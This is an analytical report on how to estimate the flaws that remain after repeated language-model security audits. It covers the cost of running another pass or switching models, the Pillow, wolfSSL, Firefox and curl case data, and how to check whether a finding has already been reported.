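The Pillow estimate based on all ten runs, 302, is less obviously wrong, but its 95% interval of 273 to 361 is probably too narrow. Verdicts in the same batch tend to change together, and the calculation does not account for this. Wu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.71 between verdict changes in the same batch and almost none (−0.001) between changes in different batches.

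This kind of correlation makes the numbers of singletons and doubletons vary more by chance, without consistently raising or lowering the estimate. When Theodoro simulated the loss of 12 consecutive actions at a time, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true total in only about 56% of trials. Adjusting the interval for differences between sessions raised this to 95%, but made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide.

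The published Pillow counts are not detailed enough for a similar adjustment. A team with its own incidence table could resample whole batches or files instead of individual findings, so that findings that tend to appear together stay together.

### High saturation with low recall

The ten Pillow runs found an estimated 80% of what they could reach, but only four of the 21 vulnerabilities that later became public. More runs could have added only one, because only five of the 21 reached the model. Fourteen of the other sixteen were never on the list of places to examine, including eight of a type for which the system had no rule. A filter removed the remaining two.

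Different harnesses can also miss the same vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues ran five setups, using four harnesses, on an old version of wolfSSL and compared the results with 64 vulnerabilities fixed later. All five setups missed the same 21 of them. Four of those 21 were in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the harnesses could parse.

A model can also have access to the right code every time and still miss the flaw. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Each model audited each plugin three times with each of five prompts, for a total of 90 audits per plugin. Across the four plugins, the models' detection rates ranged from 35% to 63%, but none of the 90 audits of Responsive Lightbox, an image-gallery plugin, found its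 vulnerability. The researchers reran the public exploit and confirmed that it worked.

The plugin first escapes text from a visitor, which would normally prevent it from running as a script. It then rewrites the escaped text in a way that makes an attack possible again. The models that examined this code noticed the escaping and concluded that the text was safe, according to their logs. The vulnerability also depends on a setting that is off by default, so other models may have skipped the code.

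The flaw may still be possible to find after 90 misses. If each audit had a 1% chance of finding it, all 90 would miss it about 40% of the time. But a team running ten passes would very likely miss it too, and its counts of flaws found exactly once or twice would give no evidence that this one existed. Comparing lists from all six models would not have helped either.

Consistent results did not indicate high recall in this study. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with the same outcome in all three repeats for 95% of plugin-prompt combinations, but it found the known vulnerability only 48% of the time. Qwen 3.5 had a detection rate of exactly 35% in every repeat, but it had the same outcome in all three repeats for only half of the combinations.

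### Missed merges and false positives

The problems on Conduit and Pillow mostly make estimates too low. Missed merges and false positives can make them far too high, especially when they add singletons, because Chao2 squares the number of singletons.

Suppose ten of Pillow's 55 singletons were repeats, under different line numbers, of findings that at least three runs had reported. Merging them would reduce the union from 243 to 233 and the singletons from 55 to 45. With the back-calculated 23 doubletons, the estimate would fall from 302 to about 273, so the ten missed merges would have inflated it by about 29 findings.

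In Theodoro's experiments, the reliability of the estimate depended heavily on how records were matched. With exact identifiers for each action, which audit reports lack, the 95% interval contained the true total about 95% of the time in both test environments. When Theodoro instead matched records by what the action did, the rate fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other. In that case the main problem was false matches between different actions with the same effect.

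False positives affect the estimate most when they are singletons. Suppose 28 of Pillow's 55 singletons are false and all the other findings are real. Removing the false ones leaves 215 findings, 27 of them singletons. The Chao2 estimate then falls from 302 to 229, and the estimated number still missing falls from 59 to 14. If the false positives had appeared in all ten runs, removing them would have lowered the estimated total by 28 but left the estimated number missing unchanged.

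The results from Tal and colleagues may have both problems. Of their 161 unmatched findings, 80 appeared in one run and 24 in two. Chao2 gives a total of 161 + (4/5) × 80² / (2 × 24), or about 268 findings, which would leave about 107 still to be found. Many of the 268 may be false positives or repeats. The calculation also pools five configurations, so it does not estimate how many findings any one of them could reach.

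Confirming findings before counting them would remove the false positives, but the team has to apply the same check to every finding. If the team saved effort by checking only findings that at least two passes reported, it would remove all the singletons, and Chao2 would then estimate that nothing was missing, however many flaws remained. Requiring two reports is also a poor way to remove false positives, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

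Applying the same check to every finding still changes what the estimate covers. If the team counts only findings with a working proof of concept, the estimate covers flaws that the setup can both find and prove, and leaves out real flaws too difficult to reproduce in the team's test environment.

### Evidence from fuzzing

Researchers have studied the reliability of these estimators more closely in fuzzing, where the unknown total is the amount of code a fuzzer could ever reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a large test of 12 estimators, including Chao2 and the jackknife. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the hypotheses and methods before the experiments begin, so it contains no results.

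Researchers plan to generate 100 programs, averaging about 100,000 lines each, for which they know exactly what code is reachable. They will fuzz each program 100 times for at least 24 hours and check how often the estimators' 90% intervals contain the true total.

A second test in the plan doesn't require knowing the true total. Liyanage and colleagues will divide the same fuzzing campaign into longer or shorter blocks of time, such as 60 minutes instead of 15, and see whether the estimate changes. The estimate should stay about the same because the block length is arbitrary. They cite a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues in which this kind of change made the estimates unreliable. Those estimates were of how many small, deliberately introduced changes to a program its tests could ever detect.

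An audit team can run the same check by combining its passes into pairs and recalculating the estimate. A large change would be a warning, but a small one is little reassurance. In the toy audit, four separate passes give an expected Chao2 total of about 64 and the same passes combined into two pairs give about 60, although the true total is 100.

In later work from the same research group, *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimators that assume no particular distribution can be inaccurate and unstable, and often give totals that are too high. They tested whether six specific distributions would do better on seven programs. The distribution that fitted the data best, Zipf–Mandelbrot, gave no more accurate totals than the existing estimators. An audit team should therefore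 be cautious about extending a yield curve just because a formula fits the first few passes well.

Studies of fuzzing disagree on whether the estimates are too high or too low. In a second registered report, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake and colleagues say that earlier evaluations found the estimated totals consistently too low. They suspect the cause is that modern fuzzers learn from their earlier inputs. Independent audit passes don't learn from earlier passes, so error rates measured in fuzzing may not apply to them.

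That second report also describes a planned test of a proposed rule, which is to trust the estimate only once the number of singletons has fallen to the number of doubletons. From that point on, if all items are equally likely to turn up, the number still unseen will be no larger than the number of singletons. The rule fails badly in the toy audit, where detection probabilities differ. After two passes, the expected counts are 20.8 singletons and 32.1 doubletons, which satisfies the rule, but 47 flaws are still undetected.

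### What a lower bound can support

An estimate that is probably too low can still be useful for a particular setup. If Pillow's findings were correctly merged and all real, an estimate of 59 missing findings would be a good reason to expect more from further runs, and a stronger one if the true number were higher. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that few findings remain, as Gemma-4-31B's two runs on Conduit show.

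This argument works only if missed merges and false positives have not pushed the estimate above the true total. A team that wants to use the estimate as a lower bound should therefore recheck its singletons for duplicates and confirm as many as it can.

A claim should also distinguish the findings already collected from everything the setup could report. Žatuchin (2026) makes this distinction in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, a study that asked language models the same shopping questions repeatedly. Across six configurations, ten answers typically recovered 93% to 95% of what fifteen answers had found, but those percentages do not measure how complete the fifteen answers were. Similarly, five Pillow runs found 85.7% of what ten runs found, but only about 69% of the estimated total of 302.

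Wu and colleagues describe their estimate carefully, as "the population reachable by this rule set and candidate stage". A full statement of the Pillow result could read:

> Ten runs of gpt-5-mini, with the same rules and list of candidates, reported 243 distinct locations in one version of Pillow, 55 of them in only one run. None of the 243 has been confirmed. If duplicate reports were matched correctly, the Chao2 estimate is that this setup would eventually report about 300 locations, and possibly many more. The estimate includes false positives and excludes flaws that the setup cannot find. The ten runs reported 4 of 21 vulnerabilities that became public later.

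It would be wrong to shorten this to "the audit found 80% of Pillow's vulnerabilities".

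## Choosing between another pass, another model and stopping

The number of new findings to expect from another pass is only part of the decision. A team also needs to know how many of them will turn out to be real, what a real one is worth, and what the whole pass costs. It should run the pass if

n × q × V > R + M + n × c

Here n is the expected number of new distinct findings, q is the share of them that checking will confirm, and V is the value of one confirmed finding. R is the cost of the run, M is the cost of merging its reports with the earlier ones, and c is the cost of checking one new finding. Repeats don't need checking because merging attaches them to findings the team has already judged.

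Dividing the right-hand side by n × q gives the cost per confirmed finding. V is hard to price, but a team can compare the cost per finding with what it would pay an outside researcher for the same report. If q × V is less than c, the team should stop even if the next run is free, because checking a new finding costs more, on average, than the finding is worth.

### The eleventh run of Pillow

Wu and colleagues paid an average of $161 for each of their ten runs. A run reported 134 findings on average, so the first run cost about $1.20 per finding. An eleventh run should add at most 5.5 new findings, at a cost of at least $29 each, or $32 each if it adds the forecast five.

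These prices leave out the cost of checking findings. The last two columns show the full cost per confirmed finding if checking confirms 30% or 5% of the new findings. They assume that checking a finding costs $100 and that merging a run's reports costs about $1, in line with the $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings reported for PROBE.

| Run | New findings | Run price per new finding | Full cost per confirmed finding, q = 30% | Full cost per confirmed finding, q = 5% |
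|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | $1.20 | $340 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 32 | $5 | $350 | $2,100 |
| 3 | 18 | $9 | $360 | $2,200 |
| 10 | 5.5 | $29 | $430 | $2,600 |
| 11 | 5 | $32 | $440 | $2,600 |
| 20 | 2.3 | $71 | $570 | $3,400 |

From the first run to the eleventh, the run price per new finding rises about 27-fold, but the full cost per confirmed finding rises by less than a third if q stays the same. Lowering q from 30% to 5% multiplies the full cost per confirmed finding by six.

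The $100 is invented, but checking findings probably does cost far more than scanning. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports figures from Contrast Security, which sells application-security tools. Scanning a codebase of two million lines cost about $315 in model charges, and triaging the results cost about $128,000. Corgea, another security vendor, objects that repeated passes mostly enrich the companies that sell model usage.

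### Confirmation rates among singletons

The 30% is roughly what Wu and colleagues measured on 14 other projects. They used a harness to try to trigger 2,125 findings and obtained runtime evidence, such as a crash, for 644. The harness rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable, and the remaining 382 were supported only by an argument from the source code. The rate ranged from 95 of 195 findings in the machine-learning framework PyTorch to 4 of 162 in the image program ImageMagick, so a rate measured on one project is a poor estimate for another.

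Even the same project's overall confirmation rate can overstate the value of another run. The eleventh run's new findings will most resemble the existing singletons, which only one run reported. If checking confirms most of the findings that every run reported but few of the singletons, the overall rate will be much higher than the rate to expect for the new findings.

A team that has checked all its singletons doesn't need q to estimate how many confirmed flaws the next run would add. It can divide the number of confirmed singletons by the number of passes. If three of Pillow's 55 singletons were real, the eleventh run would add at most 0.3 confirmed flaws on average. Checking a random sample takes less work but is less certain. If a team checks 20 singletons and confirms none, the share that are real could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and at that rate the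 next run would add 0.7 confirmed flaws on average.

A confirmed finding is also worth less when nobody has time to fix it. Contrast's customers have an average of 106 open findings per application in code they wrote themselves, and they fix 3.4 vulnerabilities per application per month. At that rate the backlog would take 31 months to clear, so a new finding of ordinary severity is worth very little until the backlog shrinks. A team in this position would do better to spend the money on repairs.

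### A different model on the same candidates

When another run of the same setup is no longer worthwhile, a run with a different model still might be. Wu and colleagues tested this on Pillow by running six other models once each on the same 8,115 candidates.

Three of the six were newer OpenAI models. A single run of the small gpt-5-mini had already reported 72% to 78% of what each of them found, about as much as it shares with another run of itself. The ten gpt-5-mini runs together had reported 97% to 99%. A team that had finished those ten runs would therefore have faced roughly these choices:

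| Next run | Price | New findings | Run price per new finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini again | $161 | about 5 | $32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $71 | 1 to 4 | $18 to $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $869 | 1 to 4 | $217 to $869 |
| GPT-5.5 | $900 | 1 to 4 | $225 to $900 |

Switching to the expensive models would have brought no more new findings than another run of gpt-5-mini, at more than five times the price. Starting with them would not have brought more findings for the money either, since five gpt-5-mini runs cost $805 and report 208 distinct findings on average, while the one GPT-5.5 run cost $900 and reported 127.

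But nobody has checked these findings. If GPT-5.5 is right more often, its 127 findings could include more real flaws than the 208, and the team would have fewer to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight findings on the same candidates. It may have missed many real flaws or rejected many false alarms. Wu and colleagues also ran each alternative only once, so the comparison can't show how many findings ten runs of GPT-5.5 would produce.

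### Three models, almost no findings in common

A test by the security company Echo suggests the opposite. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same versions of three open-source projects, using the same audit framework and validation process. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false positives, unreachable issues and documented behaviour. One issue was reported by all three models, 20 were each reported by two, and the other 100 were each reported by only one.

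No model made the others unnecessary. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but Sol had the most on one of the projects, and GLM-5.3 found validated issues that neither of the others reported. The hunt cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. A team that had used only Mythos could have run the other two as well for another $52, plus the cost of checking their findings.

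Part of the disagreement may be about judgement rather than detection. In one JavaScript package, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Testing showed that its severity was low. Because Sol had also noticed the behaviour, counting only reported vulnerabilities would overstate how much the models differed.

The models' severity ratings are also a poor guide to V. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, but automated proof-of-concept tests confirmed 31 at high severity.

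### Whether the candidate list explains the difference

On Pillow, every model judged the same list of places in the code, so the models could not choose different places to read. That plausibly explains why the result differs from Echo's, and the much lower overlap between the ten Codex runs on Pillow supports this explanation.

The 64 later-fixed vulnerabilities in wolfSSL provide a more direct test. Using one list of 6,099 candidates, Wu and colleagues found 33 of the 64 with gpt-5-mini, and adding Kimi K2.5, from a different developer, raised the total to only 35. Three other harnesses with other models then added eight more. The harness can matter a lot even with the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 found 15 of the 64 in Anthropic's harness and three in Visa's.

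*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared general-purpose agents with specialised detectors on 265 known vulnerabilities. The agents found the most, but the specialised detectors found some that the agents missed.

However, a shared list does not guarantee agreement. Sonnet 4.6 reported eight findings on Pillow and an average gpt-5-mini run reported 134, so they had at most eight in common, about 6% of their combined total. The 97% to 99% figure comes from three models made by the same company as gpt-5-mini, whereas Echo's three models came from three different companies.

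The number of runs matters too. One gpt-5-mini run covered about three-quarters of another model's findings, and it took ten to cover nearly all of them. If Echo ran each model once, many of its 100 single-model issues may be ones that another model would have reported on a second try. Contrast's test suggests how large this effect can be, because it compared a scanner with itself as well as with others:

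| Comparison | Findings common to all three |
|---|---|
| Three gpt-5-mini runs on Pillow, fixed candidates | about 48% |
| Three runs of one scanner, Contrast | 17% |
| Three different scanners, Contrast | 5% |
| Three models, Echo | 0.8% |

These tests used different code and counting rules, so only the two Contrast figures are at all comparable. Those figures suggest that much of the disagreement between scanners would have appeared between runs of one scanner.

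Echo's validation probably lowered the overlap further, because models often report the same false positives and validation removes them. The Pillow figures still include all of these shared false positives.

The candidate list therefore probably explains part of the difference, but these studies can't show how much. A better test would run each of Echo's models at least twice with a fixed list and at least twice without one, then compare the overlap within each model with the overlap between models. A team can make the same comparison on its own code. If a second run of the current model adds nearly as many new findings as a first run of another, switching models offers little more than an extra pass would.

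No model could have found the 16 later Pillow vulnerabilities that were missing from the list. To find those, the team would have to change the search rules or the filter.

### An estimate from Echo's counts

Treating Echo's three models as three passes gives 121 distinct issues, 100 singletons and 20 doubletons. The Chao2 estimate is then

121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) = 287.7

or about 288 issues, of which 167 remain unreported.

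This estimate is weak even for its kind. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 213 to 423, and the first-order jackknife gives a total of only 188. With so few samples, errors in merging duplicates also affect the estimate a lot. If ten of the singletons were five issues that two models had described differently, Chao2 would fall to 224.

Chao2 also assumes that the samples differ only by chance, but these three came from different models. If each model is good at finding flaws that the others tend to miss, the estimate will be too high, whereas Chao2 estimates are usually too low. The counts don't show which error is larger, and they also combine three projects. They support trying another model or another run on this code, but they don't give a useful estimate of how many flaws it contains.

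### Many cheap models or one strong one

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested 50 models on 50 public CVEs, running each combination ten times for a total of 25,000 trials. The strongest model was expected to find 26.7 of the 50 CVEs in a single pass. A team would have to spend $41 on repeated scans with that model to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more. A mix of cheap models reached the same target for under $1.

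The researchers predicted each model's chance of finding each CVE from several underlying scores for models and CVEs. If those predictions were exact, the number of successes in ten runs would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a weighted coin. The actual results varied more. The researchers report a κ of 6.8 for the parameter that describes this extra variation. Under the usual definition, that makes the variance over ten runs about 2.2 times the binomial variance.

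Extra variation of this kind favours a mix of models. Suppose a model's predicted chance of finding a certain sort of flaw is 20%, but its real chance varies from flaw to flaw around that average, with κ = 6.8. Ten runs of this model would miss about 25% of such flaws, because its real chance of finding some of them is close to zero. Ten different models with the same average would miss about 11% if their blind spots were unrelated, but mixing models gains nothing if they all have the same blind spots.

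The study's CVEs make repetition look more useful than it would be in an ordinary audit. The researchers chose CVEs that models find on some runs and miss on others. This excludes flaws that every run finds and flaws that no run finds, and extra passes don't help with either kind. A target of 45 out of 50 is realistic only because the researchers left out the flaws that no run finds.

The $41 and $1 figures also cover only scanning. If checking a report costs $100, a single extra false positive from the cheap models would cost more than the $40 saved.

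A small test by the security vendor Hacktron shows the same trade-off. It ran eight models several times each and recorded how often they reported two particular flaws:

| Model | Flaw A | Flaw B | Average findings per run | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 | $3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 | $79 |
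| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1,120 | $122 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash was the cheapest of these four and found flaw B every time. But at $100 per check, checking every finding on its average list would cost $26,400, compared with $3,000 for GPT-5.4. Two flaws are far too few to rank the models, but enough to show that the price of a scan is a bad way to choose a model.

### Firefox and successive models

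Firefox had undergone years of fuzzing and expert review before language models became useful. In 2025, its maker Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. This steady rate might have suggested that bugs were being found about as fast as programmers introduced them.

Three announcements in 2026 then reported large numbers of new bugs:

| Announcement | Model | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
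| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of high severity |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of high severity |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 81 vulnerabilities, rated high severity |

The March figures come from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The 22 vulnerabilities were among 112 reports, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The April figures come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), and the November figures from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

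The model, the harness and the effort all changed as the count rose from 22 to 271, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone. After fixing the bugs Anthropic had reported, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. The harness could run test cases to check whether a suspected bug was real. Mozilla first used it with Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, which let an attacker break out of the restricted process that displays a web page. It then spread the work over many virtual machines, each assigned to one file. More than 100 people contributed code.

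Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses. Its April count comes closest to separating their effects. Of the 423 security bugs it fixed that month, the harness found about 308 with Mythos Preview and about 37 with other models. But Mozilla does not say how much it ran each model or on which files, and earlier models had already found some of the easier bugs. A fair comparison would give each model the same files, harness and budget.

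The November result is even harder to compare. Programmers had been changing Firefox for months, so some of the 81 vulnerabilities may not have existed in April. Others may have been in files that Mozilla had not scanned, since its scans concentrated on selected areas of the code. The total therefore doesn't show how many flaws Mythos Preview missed in the code it examined.

CVE counts can't show whether Mozilla is finding more bugs, because Mozilla changed how it publishes them. In Firefox 150, three CVE records covered 316 bugs found internally. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), so the number of CVEs would rise even if the number of bugs did not.

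The age of some bugs is better evidence that the earlier methods had left real flaws behind. Mozilla's published examples include a 15-year-old bug in the code for an HTML element and a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. All the earlier fuzzing and review had missed both. The steady yield of 2025 depended on the methods then in use, and a change of method exposed hundreds of bugs within months.

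Mozilla said in May that it had not found all the remaining bugs. Josh Aas (2026), a co-founder of the certificate service Let's Encrypt, guessed in July that well-resourced projects might use language models to remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year. Aas gave Firefox as an example of a project making rapid progress, and added that a project with no vulnerabilities left probably couldn't know it.

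### Telling a pass what earlier passes found

A team that runs another pass must also decide whether to give the model the earlier findings. Without them, the model will report many of the same problems again. Including them lets it skip those problems and search elsewhere.

On Pillow, the saving would be small. About 96% of an eleventh run's findings would be repeats, but merging them costs only about $1. The harness could also remove every candidate flagged as buggy in an earlier run, but that is at most about 700 of the 8,115, so the model would still examine more than 90% of the list. The saving could be much larger with an agent that searches freely, since it might spend hours proving a flaw that the team has already fixed.

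Telling the model about earlier findings can also make it miss flaws. If the prompt lists the download page as a known problem, the model may treat the whole page as finished and overlook a missing permission check in the same function. If the list includes rejected findings, the model is less likely to correct a wrong rejection. But known flaws can be useful leads. Aas recommends searching for variants of every vulnerability a team fixes, which requires telling the model about the original.

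An informed pass also invalidates the overlap estimate. If five more Pillow runs skipped all known findings and added the 21 new ones in the forecast, the union would grow to 264 and the singletons to 76. The doubletons would stay at 23, because no later run could repeat an earlier finding. With 15 passes, Chao2 would give a total of about 381. The estimated number still missing would rise from 59 to 117, even though the runs had found 21 of the missing findings.

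The removal method still works in principle, because a pass that skips known findings resembles one on repaired code. But it keeps its usual bias, and it also assumes that the informed pass searches the rest of the code exactly as a blind one would. If the model uses the time it saves to search more thoroughly, the second pass will find more and the estimate will rise.

A team that wants to estimate what remains and also build on earlier findings can run its blind passes first, calculate the estimate, and then start informed passes. It should record the informed findings separately from the incidence table. To update the estimate later, it needs more blind passes on the same version of the code.

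## Checking whether a finding is new to the project and to other finders

A confirmed finding may not be new. The maintainers may have recently fixed it, or someone else may have just reported it. Public records can show the fix, but they usually don't show the other report.

### Public checks

The first place to look is the project's current development branch. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, a significant part of the security reports kernel developers receive concerns bugs they have already fixed. Audits go out of date quickly. In a little over three weeks in autumn 2026, developers of the data-transfer tool curl merged more than 300 commits and fixed about 200 bugs, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

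A team with a proof of concept should run it on the newest commit as well as the audited one. If the proof works only on the older code, the team can find the commit that stopped it by bisecting, or repeatedly halving the range of commits to test. The team should then read that commit, because an unrelated change may have stopped the proof from working without fixing the root cause.

The next place to check is published advisories, starting with the project's own. Stenberg explains that curl's maintainers merge the fix for a minor vulnerability as soon as it works but publish the CVE record only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later. Some fixes never get a record. For example, curl used to wrongly accept certain certificates if a hostname began with a dot. The maintainers fixed this in December 2025 but thought it too unlikely to hurt anyone to deserve a CVE ID. The reporter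 appealed, and in June 2026 MITRE, which rules on such disputes, sided with curl. Someone who discovers this bug in an old release today won't find a CVE record for it, but the fix is in the commit history.

The third check is the public issue tracker, which has become much more useful for curl. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so an outsider should now be able to search most new reports. Searching for the function and the behaviour works better than searching for the word "vulnerability", because the first reporters to use the new system seldom mentioned security in their titles. Closed issues are also worth searching. The tag "vuln:NONE" marks a report that the maintainers have assessed and do not consider a vulnerability.

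Finally, the behaviour may already be documented, or the maintainers may have accepted the risk. In May 2026, curl received a report from a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Three others were documented limitations, and the last was an ordinary bug. The kernel's developers publish a threat model, which describes the attacks the kernel is supposed to resist, and ask reporters to have their AI tools read it before evaluating a bug.

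### The private queue

A finding can pass all four checks and still already be in the maintainers' private queue. A private report on GitHub arrives "with no public trace", according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers are using this channel at record scale. Maintainers may also have unpublished results from their own scans. In June 2026, curl's team was itself using four AI tools, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

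This blind spot lasted 29 days for the most serious curl flaw of 2026. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run code on the victim's machine. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw on 15 September, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours, but the details became public only on 14 October. Before then, a second finder could have checked every public source and concluded that the flaw was new.

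An outsider can therefore claim only that no public record matched the finding on a given date. To learn more, they have to report the finding and ask. The answer may still be incomplete, because the kernel's security team keeps its reports and discussions confidential even after the fix is released.

### Flaws the model remembers

A language model may report a flaw because its training data included the advisory. The public checks should catch such a finding in an audit, but in a test of the model, findings like this overstate its ability to find unknown flaws.

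One solution is to test on flaws that nobody has published. Microsoft did this with MDASH, a harness that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. The test used StorageDrive, an unreleased driver that Microsoft uses in job interviews with security researchers. MDASH found all 21 planted vulnerabilities with no false positives, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. The models can't have memorised those flaws, because the driver was never released. MDASH also found 96% of past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and 100% in another, as InfoQ (2026) reported, but the models may have read about some of those. Planted flaws tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so the StorageDrive result doesn't show that MDASH would find every unknown flaw in a real driver.

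The other solution is to use real flaws that became public only after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Each flaw should be dated by its first public trace, which may appear well before the CVE record. For a minor curl vulnerability, the issue, the discussion and the fix may all be online weeks earlier. If a harness uses several models, the flaws must have become public after the latest cutoff. The agents must also be unable to search the web or read later commits.

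Comparing a model's results on flaws from before and after the cutoff gives a rough measure of how much memory helps, but the comparison needs a large sample. Suppose a model finds 24 of 40 older flaws (60%) and 18 of 40 newer ones (45%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The newer flaws may also be harder to find, if earlier tools have already removed the easy ones.

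Knowledge of old flaws can also help a model find new ones. The Mythos scan of curl used the project's list of past vulnerabilities to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. But other people may well be looking for the same variants. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who search for similar mistakes and incomplete fixes as soon as curl announces new CVEs.

### Several people running the same tools

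In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that duplicates arise because more than one person runs the same tools. The talk included figures on the time between reports and the share that were real, but no duplicate rate. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg warns that a report may duplicate one the project has already seen seven times, but this is advice rather than a measurement.

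curl did run an accidental experiment. It closed its intake for the whole of July 2026, after a period in which it had received more than one report a day. Stenberg expected a rush in August with more duplicates than usual, since many people could have found the same flaws while they waited. The first report came 30 minutes after reopening, but only seven arrived that week, and one of them was a confirmed new vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, reported. Perhaps most finders had never saved their reports, or had moved on to other projects that were still open. Either way, the number of reports a project receives is a poor measure of how many people have found something.

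Linux kernel developers describe duplicate reports as routine. In April, kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, complained of "enormous duplication" on the security mailing list, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He said people were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

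The kernel's rules now require anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day". But reporters must not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug. They should mention that they have one and let the maintainers ask for it privately.

These accounts are good evidence that duplicates are common, but they don't give a rate. They may also make finders' results look more alike than they are. A maintainer notices a flaw that five people report, but has no reason to count the flaws reported only once, and never sees those that a finder kept private.

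### Whether a report that anyone can regenerate still has value

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that this duplication removes the reason for treating security reports differently from other bug reports. Under the old arrangement, the reporter gave the project a rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready, and the project owed the reporter a prompt answer and public credit in return.

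Valsorda argues that outside vulnerability reports are less valuable now that maintainers and attackers can both run language models. Maintainers don't need a stranger to find bugs for them, and keeping a bug secret protects much less when attackers can find it too. The hard part is deciding which of the model's findings are real, and an unknown reporter can't help much with that because maintainers have no reason to trust the reporter's judgement. Valsorda concludes that triage, fast repairs and prevention are now a better use of time than answering reports.

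curl's figures give some support to the claim that an inbox is no better than a model's raw output. In April 2026, about 15% to 16% of the reports that curl received were confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the maintainers confirmed five, or 11%. They had raised their standard for a vulnerability in the meantime, so the real difference may be even smaller.

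The weaker premise is that anyone can get the same results. That depends on the flaw. If k other people each run one independent pass with a similar setup, the formula for repeated passes gives the chance that at least one of them has it too, 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Detection probability | 3 other people | 10 other people | 50 other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
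| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

On a project as popular as curl or Linux, even a flaw that only one pass in twenty reports is probably known to someone else. On a small library that few people audit, a report of such a flaw may be the only warning the maintainers get. Different models' findings on the same code overlap little, which suggests that p can be high for people using one model and close to zero for everyone else.

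curl's use-after-free is a good counterexample. People had been scanning curl with AI for months, yet this report was valuable enough for the maintainers to bring the next release forward by two weeks. Valsorda does concede that open models may need one to three months to catch up with the best restricted ones. For a flaw like this one, that is long enough for a private report to protect users.

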